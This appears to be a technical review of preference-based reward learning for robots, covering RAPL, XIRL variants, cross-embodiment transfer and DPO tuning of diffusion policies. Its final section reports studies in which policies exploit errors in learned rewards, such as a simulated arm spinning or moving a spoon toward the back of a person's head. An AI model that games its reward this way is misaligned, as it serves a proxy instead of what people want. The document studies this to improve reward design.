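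It is hard to tell people apart with so few answers each. Kim and Kim, in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a method designed to infer a hidden description of each user can end up ignoring that description when answers are sparse, so that everyone gets the same reward. Their remedy adds fictitious users whose preferences mirror those of real ones, and it improved predictions of individual preferences. For RAPL, it is safer to pool only rankings of videos that differ in ways everyone judges alike.

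### Labels from vision-language models

A model that takes in both video and text could rank triplets in place of people, who get tired. Language-model developers already use one model's judgments to train another. In 2024, Tian and colleagues argued that this approach didn't carry over directly to robots because there was a lack of good open models that accept inputs from different robots. VLP, the 2025 model that picks the better of two robot videos, suggests that this is becoming less of an obstacle.

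Bias in the model's rankings is a bigger worry than random mistakes. Suppose the model tends to favor brightly lit videos. Its rankings will then agree with brightness even in triplets where a person's ranking would have contradicted it. The contradiction rate falls toward zero, and a thousand labels are no better than a hundred. The model's rankings also can't reflect an owner's wish to have the blocks pushed together unless the owner states it.

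An audit would reveal such a bias, but as with the matched videos, it takes about 60 checks without an error to put the true error rate below 5%. Those checks take over two hours. Judging by the simulated results, training on 60 of the owner's own rankings instead should give a success rate near 60%. Machine labels therefore make the most sense when many owners or tasks can share one audit.

### When to stop

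RAPL's curve comes from one simulated task, so an owner can't look up the right number in it. Checking progress along the way is more reliable:

1. Rank 30 triplets and keep them out of training. Film 20 matched pairs of videos that differ only in a distractor. For comparison, film a few pairs that differ only by the smallest change in behavior the owner would mind.
2. Rank 25 more triplets and train the linear layer on them. Count how many held-out rankings the encoder orders correctly, and in how many matched pairs the distractor changes the reward less than the behavior does.
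3. Add another 25 rankings, retrain on all of them, and look at the held-out rankings where the new encoder differs from the old one. If it corrects five and spoils none, the odds of that happening by luck are 1 in 32, so more rankings are probably still helping.
4. Stop when two batches in a row bring no such improvement and every matched pair passes.

The owner's consistency limits the held-out score. If they contradict themselves on 5 of 20 repeated triplets, they give the wrong answer about 15% of the time, so even a perfect encoder will agree with only about 26 of the 30 held-out rankings.

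If the score has leveled off but some matched pairs still fail, the owner should film new videos in which the distractor is not correlated with quality. If the matched pairs pass but the score stays well below the owner's limit, the frozen network may lack the feature they care about, which they can confirm with the linear fit described earlier.

This rule misses small gains, since going from 80% to 85% changes only one or two of the 30 held-out rankings. Detecting that would take hundreds of held-out rankings, which would be more useful as training data. Repeated checks against the same 30 also inflate the score slightly, so it's worth ranking 20 new triplets as a final check before training a policy, which takes much longer.

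## Learning from videos of other robots or of poor attempts

Ranking videos takes hours, so an owner who replaces a robot will want to reuse the old rankings. Many owners also have videos of a person doing the task by hand, or of a robot failing at it. An encoder can train on all of these, but the robot's or person's body becomes a distractor, and it is harder to ignore than block color because it fills much of the image and moves as the task progresses.

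### How a body gets into the reward

If every ranked video shows the same arm, the rankings don't train the encoder to either keep or ignore the arm's appearance. Suppose an encoder describes the task with two numbers and the type of arm with a third. An expert frame from the arm in the videos is (1, 0, 0). On a new arm, a good frame is (1, 0, 3) and a bad one is (0, 1, 3). Under cosine distance, the good frame is 0.68 from the expert frame and the bad one is 1 away. Without the third number, the distances would be 0 and 1. The good frame is still closer, but the third number shrinks the gap by about two thirds, so smaller errors elsewhere in the embedding can reverse the order.

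The reward can go further wrong if the encoder uses the arm's position as a sign of progress. Suppose the encoder outputs one number, the blocks' progress toward the goal plus half the gripper's progress. On the old robot, the gripper travels alongside the blocks, so the number runs from 0 to 1.5 and fits every ranking. The new robot's longer fingers keep its gripper 0.4 behind the blocks. When the blocks reach the goal, the number is only 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. It reaches the expert's 1.5 when the blocks are about 13% past the goal, so the reward teaches the new robot to overshoot.

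The riskiest mix of videos, and a natural one to collect, combines an owner's good demonstrations with the robot's failed attempts. An encoder that detects only whether a hand is in the image can then separate the good videos from the bad ones. To prevent this, some good videos have to show the robot and some bad ones the hand. The staged triplet described earlier also works here. If the best and worst videos show the hand and the middle one shows the robot, a single ranking is inconsistent with an encoder that detects only whose body is in view.

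### RAPL's reward on a new robot

Tian and colleagues trained RAPL's encoder on videos of one simulated robot and used the resulting reward to train a different one, without any new rankings. In X-Magical, the ranked videos showed a short stick pushing objects. The learner was a gripper in the avoiding task and a medium-length stick in the grouping task. In tabletop manipulation, the ranked videos showed a Franka arm and the learner was a Kuka arm. They trained the Kuka's policy from scratch, so only the reward had to transfer. In their illustrated Kuka example, the expert video also shows a Franka, so the encoder had to match frames across the two arms.

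In all three tests, policies trained on RAPL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward, while policies trained on the other learned rewards scored barely above zero. In the Kuka test, RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.47 with the ground-truth reward, compared with 0.31 for direct prediction. On images of the Kuka, RAPL's attention maps gave the arm less weight than direct prediction's maps did.

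RAPL's advantage on the Kuka is mostly the one it already had on the Franka, where it scored 0.59 and direct prediction scored 0.38. Both lost about a fifth of their correlation on the Kuka, so these results don't show that RAPL copes better with the change of body itself. The measure is also noisy, since the ImageNet encoder, which received no training on either robot, went from −0.09 on the Franka to 0.12 on the Kuka, a bigger change than either of the others.

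In the grouping test, the medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time with a reward learned from the short stick's videos. Policies for the short stick had succeeded about 60% of the time, because such a small agent struggles to keep two objects together. Tian and colleagues report the gain as 33% in the 2023 paper, which is the relative increase, and as 20% in the extended version, which is the increase in percentage points.

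A reward that had memorized how the short stick moves would have hurt performance with the medium stick, so the rise is good evidence that the encoder learned something about the objects. But the two sticks differ mainly in length, and both arms are jointed industrial designs. Neither paper tests a reward learned from videos of human hands.

### Mixed-quality videos from several robots

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown made the problem harder in their 2024 study by combining different bodies with poor attempts. They used the original X-Magical task, in which an agent pushes three blocks into a zone. The four agents were a short, a medium and a long stick, and a gripper that can also pinch blocks. The ground-truth reward at each step is the share of blocks in the zone.

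To get videos of varying quality, the researchers trained a good policy for each agent and then made its actions increasingly random. This gave 200 training videos and 400 test videos per agent, split evenly by the number of blocks delivered. The encoders learned from videos of the short stick, long stick and gripper. The researchers then used each reward to train the medium stick, with five random seeds, and measured the ground-truth reward its policies collected.

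They compared six ways of learning a reward. XIRL, the method of Zakka and colleagues that scores an image by its distance from a goal embedding, appears twice, once with only successful videos and once with the mixed ones. The new variant, XIRL-Buckets, first sorts the mixed videos into groups of similar quality and applies TCC only within each group. A simulated person supplied all the judgments. The table gives Kendall's tau between learned and true rewards on the medium stick's test videos:

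| Method | What it learned from | Kendall's tau | Resulting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, good videos | 200 successes per agent | 0.78 | quickly deliver all three blocks |
| Direct prediction | mixed videos, 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | good, but below XIRL on good videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | mixed videos, sorted by quality | 0.52 | slightly below direct prediction |
| XTriplets | mixed videos, ranked triplets | 0.44 | poor |
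| Goal classifier | mixed videos, images of the finished task | 0.61 | poor |
| XIRL, mixed videos | mixed videos, no judgments of quality | 0.61 | can't get one block near the zone |

Mattson and colleagues plot the policies' rewards over training instead of giving success rates, so the last column describes those curves.

XIRL collapsed on mixed videos because TCC assumes that every video goes through the same stages. If one video ends with three blocks in the zone and another ends with none, TCC tries to match their last frames, so the learned reward rose at the end of failed videos as well as successful ones. XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos first, so a failure's last frame has to match only the last frames of similar failures. The training still doesn't push failures away from successes, though, which may be why the reward from XIRL-Buckets orders the test videos less accurately than the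 reward from direct prediction.

A new body caused surprisingly little trouble. Direct prediction's tau was between 0.79 and 0.81 on all four agents, including the one it had never seen. Training on three different bodies was apparently enough to stop the reward from depending on any of them, although the unseen agent, the medium stick, is an easy test because its length lies between those of the other two sticks. XTriplets scored only 0.22 on the short stick, whose videos it had trained on, and 0.44 on the new agent, so it had trouble learning the reward rather than transferring it to a new body.

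### What the learned rewards look like

The rewards also differed in when they rose. The reward from direct prediction jumped each time blocks entered the zone and hardly rose in between, much like the ground-truth reward. Policies trained on it were greedy, pushing as many blocks as possible in one go. They had little incentive to return for the rest because the reward hardly rose after the second block.

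XIRL trained on successful videos gave a reward signal throughout the episode. The reward rose even while the agent moved away from the zone to fetch another block, because the videos include that step. Policies trained on this reward outperformed those trained on the ground-truth reward, which stays at zero until the first block reaches the zone.

XTriplets gave fairly high rewards to frames where nothing useful was happening. Mattson and colleagues are inconsistent about the rewards it gives failed videos. They first list it among the methods that give these videos low, nearly constant rewards, but later write that it predicts rewards for them poorly.

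### Why good videos alone did best

None of the methods that learned from mixed videos matched XIRL trained on good ones. Mattson and colleagues conclude that mixed-quality data can transfer a policy to a new body but seems to limit how well the policy performs. Two other factors could explain part of the gap. The simulated person compared videos by their average ground-truth reward per step, so direct prediction learned to imitate that reward, which is harder to learn from than XIRL's. The task also rewards only progress, which suits TCC. TCC trained on good videos might have done much worse if the task had involved a preference such as grouping.

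Videos of clean successes are also hard to collect, and the alternatives take different amounts of human effort. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 5,000 comparisons would take four to seven hours, but those contractors watched much shorter clips. XIRL-Buckets needs about 600 judgments, one per video. However, Mattson and colleagues simulated those judgments by dividing the videos into 18 groups of 32, and a person would struggle to distinguish 18 levels of quality. They suggest a five-point scale for real people but did not test it.

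### When a distance reward is direct prediction in disguise

An obvious way to improve on XIRL would be to keep its goal-distance reward and train the encoder on people's comparisons:

r(o) = −‖f(o) − g‖²

As in XIRL, g is the goal embedding. Mattson and colleagues call this method XPrefs. They argue that it is just direct prediction with a reward that can't be positive.

An encoder can reproduce any reward R that direct prediction might learn, up to a constant shift. If M is the highest value of R, the encoder can place each image at a distance of √(M − R(o)) from g, which makes r(o) = R(o) − M. For example, if R gives three images 2, 1 and −3, then M is 2, the distances are 0, 1 and 2.24, and the new rewards are 0, −1 and −5. The differences between images stay the same. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two clips' total rewards, so both versions make the same predictions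 for clips of equal length. If one clip is longer, the shift lowers its total by an additional M for every extra frame.

The goal embedding adds nothing either. Moving g and every embedding by the same amount leaves all the distances unchanged, so g could just as well be zero. Mattson and colleagues trained XPrefs once with g taken from images of the finished task and once with g fixed at zero. Both versions led to about the same policies as direct prediction. Recomputing g from the changing encoder made training unstable, and when they did so every 1,000 steps, the loss jumped each time.

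The argument requires an encoder flexible enough to output those square roots, but RAPL trains only one linear layer on top of a frozen network. Squared distances in its embedding depend on products of the network's features, while a single linear layer that predicts reward directly can only compute a weighted sum of them. The two methods could therefore learn different rewards from the same comparisons.

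RAPL also avoids the reduction because it uses the person's choices to train distances between videos and gets its information about which behavior is good from the expert videos. XPrefs instead trains the reward itself to agree with the person's choices.

### What the triplet comparison tests

XTriplets trains on ranked triplets, as RAPL does, but the two studies differ in several other ways:

| | RAPL | XTriplets |
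|---|---|---|
| Reward | transport cost to the closest of ten expert videos | distance from an average goal embedding |
| Training rankings | 150 | 128,000 drawn, with repeats |
| Bodies in the ranked videos | one | three |
| What the person wants | progress and a particular way of working | as many blocks in the zone as possible |

Mattson and colleagues suggested video quality as one explanation for XTriplets' poor result. RAPL's rankings also covered good and bad videos, so this explanation is weaker than it seems. XTriplets also can't have lacked data.

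The reward is the more likely cause. A goal-distance reward works only if the embedding moves steadily closer to the goal as the task advances. Rankings of whole videos don't train the embedding to do this, because they don't compare one moment of a video with another. RAPL doesn't need this steady progress because transport compares a robot's early frames mainly with the expert's early frames, so a good start scores well even if its embedding is far from the finished state. The possible error in XTriplets' printed formula, described earlier, could also have contributed.

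The study therefore shows that ranked triplets alone don't produce an encoder that works with a goal-distance reward. It doesn't test RAPL's own reward on mixed bodies. Scoring the XTriplets videos with optimal transport would test this without collecting new data.

### Rewards from videos of people

Researchers have since moved toward videos of people, which are far more plentiful than robot recordings. *EasyMimic* (2026) describes three approaches: editing the videos so that people look like robots, extracting something that doesn't depend on the body (such as a reward or a list of sub-tasks), and training a shared representation of people and robots.

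Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, take the body out of the reward by measuring only how objects move. They collect first-person videos of people doing a task, such as opening a microwave, and track points on the relevant objects. A network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. The robot's reward for a step adds up, over all the points, how well the actual movement agrees with the predicted one:

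r = Σ max(cos(predicted movement, actual movement), 0)

A point that moves exactly as predicted contributes 1, one that is 45 degrees off contributes 0.71, and one that moves sideways or backwards contributes 0. As printed, the formula doesn't depend on how far the point moves, so a slight nudge in the right direction contributes as much as a full pull.

They compared this reward with VIP's, which measures distance to a goal image. Each robot policy started from ten demonstrations and practiced for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers repeated the training three times per task and tested each final policy 20 times:

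| Reward | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object motion | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Starting policy, no practice | 45% | 45% | 40% |

The robot performed worse after practicing with VIP's reward than it did without practice. In one cloth-folding run, it moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner without picking up the first one, and stopped there. The goal image showed a gripper above two stacked corners, and the reward tracked the gripper instead of the cloth. In the microwave task, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward, but the object-motion reward gave none because the microwave had not moved.

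The comparison somewhat favors the new reward, since Verghese and Atkeson trained it for each task, while VIP is a general model. In a simulated cabinet task with 300,000 training steps, the two did about equally well. The method also needs someone to name the relevant objects, a small amount of human input about what matters. Its "human preferences" are what people in the videos tended to do next, not what a particular owner wants. For example, an owner may want the robot to hold a cup by its handle, but the cup may move the same way whether or not the robot does so.

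*GenFlowRL* (2025) also builds a reward from object motion, using five videos of a human hand for each of four tasks on a real arm. The reward rose steadily as the arm carried out motions that matched the human ones. This is encouraging, but the test replayed fixed good motions, so it doesn't show what reward bad ones would get.

*Robometer* (2026) is closer to what Mattson and colleagues recommended, which was to combine direct prediction with XIRL-Buckets so that one reward marks the key events and the other guides the robot between them. Robometer trains on progress within expert videos and on comparisons between whole videos, which lets it learn from failures that have no progress labels. Its data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Its reward measures how well a task is going in general, so teaching it an owner's particular wishes would still require separate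 rankings.

Other work uses human videos to train policies directly. *Ego-CEVR* (2026) reports that additional first-person videos improved manipulation on real robots, and *BATCH* (2026) aligns human and robot recordings in time before training on both. *X-Diffusion* (2025) treats human movements that a robot can't physically copy as low-quality data, much as Mattson and colleagues treat poor attempts. It learns only part of what those movements contain.

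Adding data from more types of robots doesn't always improve training. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe et al. trained walking policies on recordings from 16 robots and found that the robots' training signals began to conflict as the number of robot types and the share of poor recordings grew. Grouping similar robots reduced the conflict. Grouping might also help an encoder that has to learn from very different arms, though Abe et al. didn't train an encoder or a reward function.

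Before using an encoder to compute a reward, an owner can check whether it represents the task separately from the body performing it. *HARP-VLA* (2026) does this with paired videos of a person and a robot performing the same behavior. Given one video from a pair, the encoder has to find the matching one. With 20 pairs, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. For a preference such as keeping two blocks together, the pairs should include several ways of reaching the same final scene, so that the encoder can't find the match from that scene alone.

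## Adjusting a real robot's policy with twenty rankings

The RAPL policies described so far were all trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a robot can practice for hundreds of rounds. Few robot owners have a simulator of their own kitchen, and a crumpling bag of chips is hard to simulate well. Practicing on the physical robot is slow, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Tian and colleagues therefore replaced reinforcement learning in their December 2024 hardware experiments with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts an existing policy using only recorded pairs of preferred and rejected behavior.

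### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. They start from a common training goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting policy. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

π*(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × exp(r(o, a) / β)

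Here o is what the robot observes, a is a sequence of actions, π_ref is the starting policy, or *reference policy*, and r is the reward. Suppose the reference policy grasps a chip bag by its edge half the time and by its middle the other half, and the edge grasp earns 2 more units of reward. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the edge grasp by e², or about 7.4, so it grasps the edge 88% of the time.

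DPO runs this calculation backwards. If a policy has raised the odds of the edge grasp by a factor of 7.4, it behaves as if that grasp were worth 2 more units. The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward, and no separate reward network is necessary. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair, with a⁺ preferred and a⁻ rejected:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a⁺|o) / π_ref(a⁺|o)] − β log [π(a⁻|o) / π_ref(a⁻|o)] )

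The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred actions 1.5 times as likely and the rejected ones half as likely, then with β = 1 the probability rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models can degenerate without this weighting.

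The loss is computed entirely from recordings, so the robot doesn't have to move during training. But DPO mostly shifts probability between behaviors the policy already produces. If the policy never picks up a cup by its handle, the owner has no recording of that grasp to prefer.

Implementers should use the formula from Rafailov and colleagues. The version that Tian and colleagues print maximizes a negative logarithm, which would make the preferred actions less likely, and it divides the probability of the preferred actions by the reference policy's probability of the rejected ones. Both are probably misprints, since Tian and colleagues' tuned policies improved.

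### Applying it to a diffusion policy

The robot in these experiments runs a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in several steps to produce a sequence of arm movements. DPO needs the probability of that sequence, but a diffusion model has no practical formula for it. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual workaround, Diffusion-DPO, which adds noise to a recorded example, measures how accurately the network predicts that noise, and treats a smaller error as a higher probability.

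For example, let the reference policy's error be 0.10 on both the preferred and the rejected movements. After some training, the new policy's error is 0.08 on the preferred movements and 0.13 on the rejected ones. The first has fallen by 0.02 and the second has risen by 0.03, a total shift of 0.05. With a scale of 10, the probability is σ(10 × 0.05) = σ(0.5) = 0.62. This calculation is an approximation. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), training with it minimizes an upper bound on the loss for the whole chain of noise-removal steps.

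A robot's policy is more complicated to adjust than an image generator because the robot goes through a full chain of noise removal each time it chooses actions, and then acts in a world that changes in response (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026). *RoDiF* treats both sequences as one decision process and derives the DPO loss for it. Tian and colleagues give only the general formula, so a reader can't tell how they computed the probabilities.

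### Turning 20 rankings into 200

Tian and colleagues followed the same procedure for each of three tasks:

1. Collect 100 demonstrations that cover several ways of doing the task, and train a diffusion policy on them.
2. Run this policy with the robot and the objects in varied starting positions, and film the results.
3. Ask the user for 20 rankings of these videos.
4. Train RAPL's encoder on the 20 rankings.
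5. Use the resulting reward to produce 200 *synthetic rankings*, which order videos by their rewards without asking the user.
6. Update the policy with DPO on the synthetic rankings.

The 200 synthetic rankings apply what the encoder learned from 20 rankings to many more examples, which DPO needs to change the policy reliably. They add no new information about what the user wants. If the reward ranks one pair in five wrongly, the policy trains on 40 wrongly ranked pairs.

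Mistakes in the synthetic rankings may follow a pattern instead of averaging out, as can happen with labels from a vision-language model. Vatsa and colleagues designed RoDiF to tolerate wrong labels, and report strong performance with 30% of the labels corrupted. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the synthetic rankings matched the user's own judgment. A robot's owner could estimate this by redoing 30 of the 200 rankings by hand.

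Twenty rankings are fewer than the 25 that left the simulated arm well short of its best performance. They may be enough here because the reward is only used to pick the better of two whole videos, which is easier than guiding the robot at every step, as reinforcement learning requires.

DPO also requires both action sequences in a pair to start from the same situation, so someone has to put the cup back in the same place between runs. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this requirement infeasible in real-world settings and relies on people stepping in to correct the robot. Resetting the scene is tedious but possible on a tabletop. Five runs from one starting position give ten pairs, so 200 pairs would take 100 runs from 20 positions. Tian and colleagues don't report how many runs they used.

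### Three tasks and how the user graded them

Each task allows a robot to finish the job in a way the user dislikes:

- **Cup.** The user wants the robot to pick up a cup of water by its handle and not touch the inside, which would contaminate the water.
- **Fork.** The user wants the robot to hold a fork by its handle, not its tines, and place it gently in a bowl instead of dropping it.
- **Chip bag.** The user wants the robot to lift a bag of chips by its edges, because squeezing the middle may crush the chips.

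A Franka arm carried out the tasks using images from one camera on its wrist and another beside the arm. The policies tested in simulation had received exact object positions, so this was the first test of RAPL with policies that work from images.

The experiment tested each policy on 15 random arrangements per task. For each arrangement, the policy sampled 100 motion plans, and a procedure that discards near-duplicates reduced them to four distinct options, or *modes*. The robot executed the most likely mode, and the user graded the result as good or bad. The score is the share of good grades.

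This scoring can make a small change in the policy look large. If 55 of the 100 plans squeeze the bag and 45 hold its edge, the robot squeezes the bag. If tuning reverses these numbers, the robot holds the edge, and the grade changes from bad to good although only ten plans in 100 have changed. After tuning, a robot that executed a randomly chosen plan would still squeeze the bag 45% of the time. The scores measure how often the preferred behavior became the policy's first choice, but not how rare the unwanted behavior became.

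### The results

Tian and colleagues compared policies that differed only in where the rankings for DPO came from. In one case, people labeled 100 rankings by hand. In the others, a learned reward produced them:

| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chip bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Hand labels | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
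| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Direct prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| TCC encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| MVP encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The last three rows use RAPL's transport reward with encoders trained without rankings. On average, the R3M policies ended up worse than the policy they started from, so tuning on bad synthetic rankings can do harm. Direct prediction with 20 rankings did not change average performance.

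Fifteen runs give a rough estimate. A score of 0.7 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 15), or about 0.12, so the differences between RAPL and the hand labels on single tasks could easily be chance. Pooling the three tasks gives 45 runs per method and supports two of the comparisons more firmly than the others:

| RAPL compared with | Gap in average score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
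| Starting policy | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| Direct prediction, 20 rankings | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| TCC or MVP encoder | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Direct prediction, 60 rankings | 0.17 | 1.6 |

Chance alone would produce a gap of 1.6 standard errors or more about one time in ten. The published scores are also rounded to one decimal, so a score of 0.7 could mean 10 or 11 good grades out of 15, and the last gap could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.0 standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would have required about 130 runs per method instead of 45. Even this estimate leaves out variation between training runs, because Tian and colleagues report a single score for each method and task.

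On the fork task, the hand labels did better than RAPL (0.7 against 0.5), though the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. A plausible reason is that the task combines two preferences, how to hold the fork and how gently to put it down. A user comparing a robot that grips the tines but places the fork gently with one that grips the handle but drops it has to weigh both preferences in a single ranking. Twenty such rankings may be too few to teach the encoder both features.

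### What "5x less" compares

Tian and colleagues say RAPL needs a fifth as much human preference data, comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 hand labels. At the pace they reported, that is about 50 minutes of ranking instead of four hours. But they didn't test smaller sets of hand labels, so 50 labels might have worked as well as 100. The most useful missing comparison is with DPO trained directly on the same 20 human rankings, which would show how much the synthetic rankings add.

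The 100 hand labels and RAPL's 20 rankings may also be in different units, as in the simulated comparison with direct prediction. The rankings, each of three videos, contained 60 pairwise comparisons. If the hand labels were pairs, they amounted to 1.7 times as many comparisons as RAPL used, rather than five times as many. RAPL used a third as many rankings as the larger direct prediction baseline and probably did better.

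Tian and colleagues write that "the end-user" graded the robot. They don't say how many people this was, whether the same person also ranked the videos, or whether the graders knew which policy was running. Knowing could have swayed the grades, because whether a gripper placed a fork gently is a judgment call. RAPL received only six to nine more good grades than direct prediction with 60 rankings, so a few generous grades for RAPL and a few strict ones for the baseline would be enough to produce the gap. Having someone else grade shuffled videos of the runs would remove this doubt with little extra work.

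### Later work on physical robots

In January 2025, *FDPP*, which adjusts diffusion policies to human preferences, still listed more long-horizon tests on real robots as future work. Several groups ran larger hardware studies in 2026, but none tested RAPL.

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, checked whether DPO is the right way to update such a policy. Two small arms folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each style, the preference methods learned from 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one. The researchers scored each run by how many of its pick-and-place steps were correct, with ten runs per policy and task and 1,170 runs in all. Averaged over the nine main tasks, the scores were:

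| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the wanted demonstrations | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.55 |
| RPO, which gives more weight to similar-looking pairs | 0.61 |
| KTO, which labels each demonstration good or bad, without pairs | 0.66 |
| RKO, which combines RPO and KTO | 0.69 |

DPO did no better than ordinary training and scored lower on four of the nine tasks. Moletta and colleagues used demonstrations by people, not rankings of the robot's own attempts, so the result may not apply to RAPL. But it suggests that a different update rule might improve RAPL's hardware scores. KTO also doesn't need pairs, so the owner wouldn't have to put objects back in the same place.

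The evidence for RKO is stronger for trousers than for sleeves. Moletta and colleagues ran a Bayesian test that counted a run as successful if it scored at least 0.75. The test gave an 87% probability that RKO beats ordinary training for trousers, but only 70% for sleeves.

Torne and colleagues, who let people compare videos on separate qualities, provide the clearest warning about overall preferences. They collected 239 to 325 compared pairs per task, many more than Tian and colleagues' 20 rankings, and ran each policy 20 times on each of four physical tasks. Policies trained on separate qualities succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 34% for policies trained on a single overall preference and 31% for policies that imitated the demonstrations. The overall-preference policies received about as many labels as the main method on most of the tasks, so a shortage of labels is unlikely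 to explain the difference.

Torne and colleagues blame the ambiguity of overall verdicts. For example, it is hard to say which attempt at plating toast is better if one uses the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula and the other drops the toast. Their tasks were longer than picking up a cup, so an owner with one simple wish may not have this problem, though an owner with several probably will.

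Small numbers of trials remain common. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel vegetables and fruit from 50 to 200 demonstrations, then refined its movements with a reward trained on one expert's grades. They report improvements of up to 40%, but their comparisons of refined policies used five trials each. Their published confidence intervals show how little a few trials can establish. Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 72% to 100%, and the same formula gives a range of 57% to 100% for five in five.

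Other groups have also trained on labels that no person provided. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to compare attempts, and a physical two-armed robot learned three tasks this way. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to RAPL's approach. It trained a network to recognize the style of a demonstration, for example whether the robot passed close to an obstacle or kept well away from it, then froze the network and used it to label demonstrations of a new task. A policy trained on those labels lets the user name the style they want.

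In simulation, the recognizer labeled 96.4% of new demonstrations correctly. On a physical arm, the researchers transferred styles from moving objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl, and from air hockey to billiards. They ran ten trials for each of four commands. The policy followed the requested style in 37 of 40 runs (92.5%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) after training without labels, a gap of about 4.5 standard errors. Each command offered two styles, so a policy that ignored the command would score about 50%.

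Hong and colleagues also ran a control in simulation that would be useful for RAPL. They shuffled the recognizer's labels among the demonstrations and retrained the policy, which then followed the requested style about as poorly as one trained without labels. The benefit therefore came from correct labels, not the extra training. Tian and colleagues could run a similar control by tuning a policy on 200 randomly ordered pairs. If that policy still improved on the starting one, some of RAPL's gain would not come from the user's preferences.

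## How a policy exploits errors in the reward

People rank a fixed set of videos, but a policy keeps producing new ones during training, and training favors those that score highest. If the learned reward mistakenly gives a high score to some behavior, the policy is likely to learn that behavior. *Reward exploitation* means that a policy scores highly on the learned reward while doing something the person does not want.

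Even a small error can be enough. Suppose a person wants a robot arm's fingertip close to a target, and the learned reward is

r = −distance + 0.05 × speed

where speed is how fast the arm spins. In the ranked videos, the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the speeds between 0 and 2. Speed then changes the score by 0.1 at most, and the reward orders about 97% of pairs correctly. During training, nothing keeps the speed below 2. An arm that stays at a distance of 1 and spins at a speed of 40 scores +1, while an arm that rests on the target scores 0.

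### Accurate rewards and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports almost exactly this behavior. The researchers used direct reward prediction on three simulated tasks: moving an arm's fingertip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The inputs were numbers such as positions and joint angles, not images.

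To get recordings of varying quality, they took a good policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A simulated person then compared every pair of recordings using the true reward. The largest set had 324 recordings and 52,326 comparisons. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. In each cell, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first:

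| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one in every task, so reinforcement learning had worked and the error was in the reward. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast movement had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the recordings. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings approached the mouth from in front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the comparisons as well as the real distance did. The policy therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, where the signed distance is negative.

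Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped little on Reacher, where going from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 4% to 10%. With a simulated running robot, however, the learned reward roughly matched the true one once the data set was large enough. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### What made the errors worse

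Eight of Reacher's 13 input numbers are distractors, such as joint angles and rotation speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed them a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and removing all eight improved it drastically. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there, the signed distance, is also part of the true reward. A reward learned from an encoder that discards every distractor can therefore still be bad.

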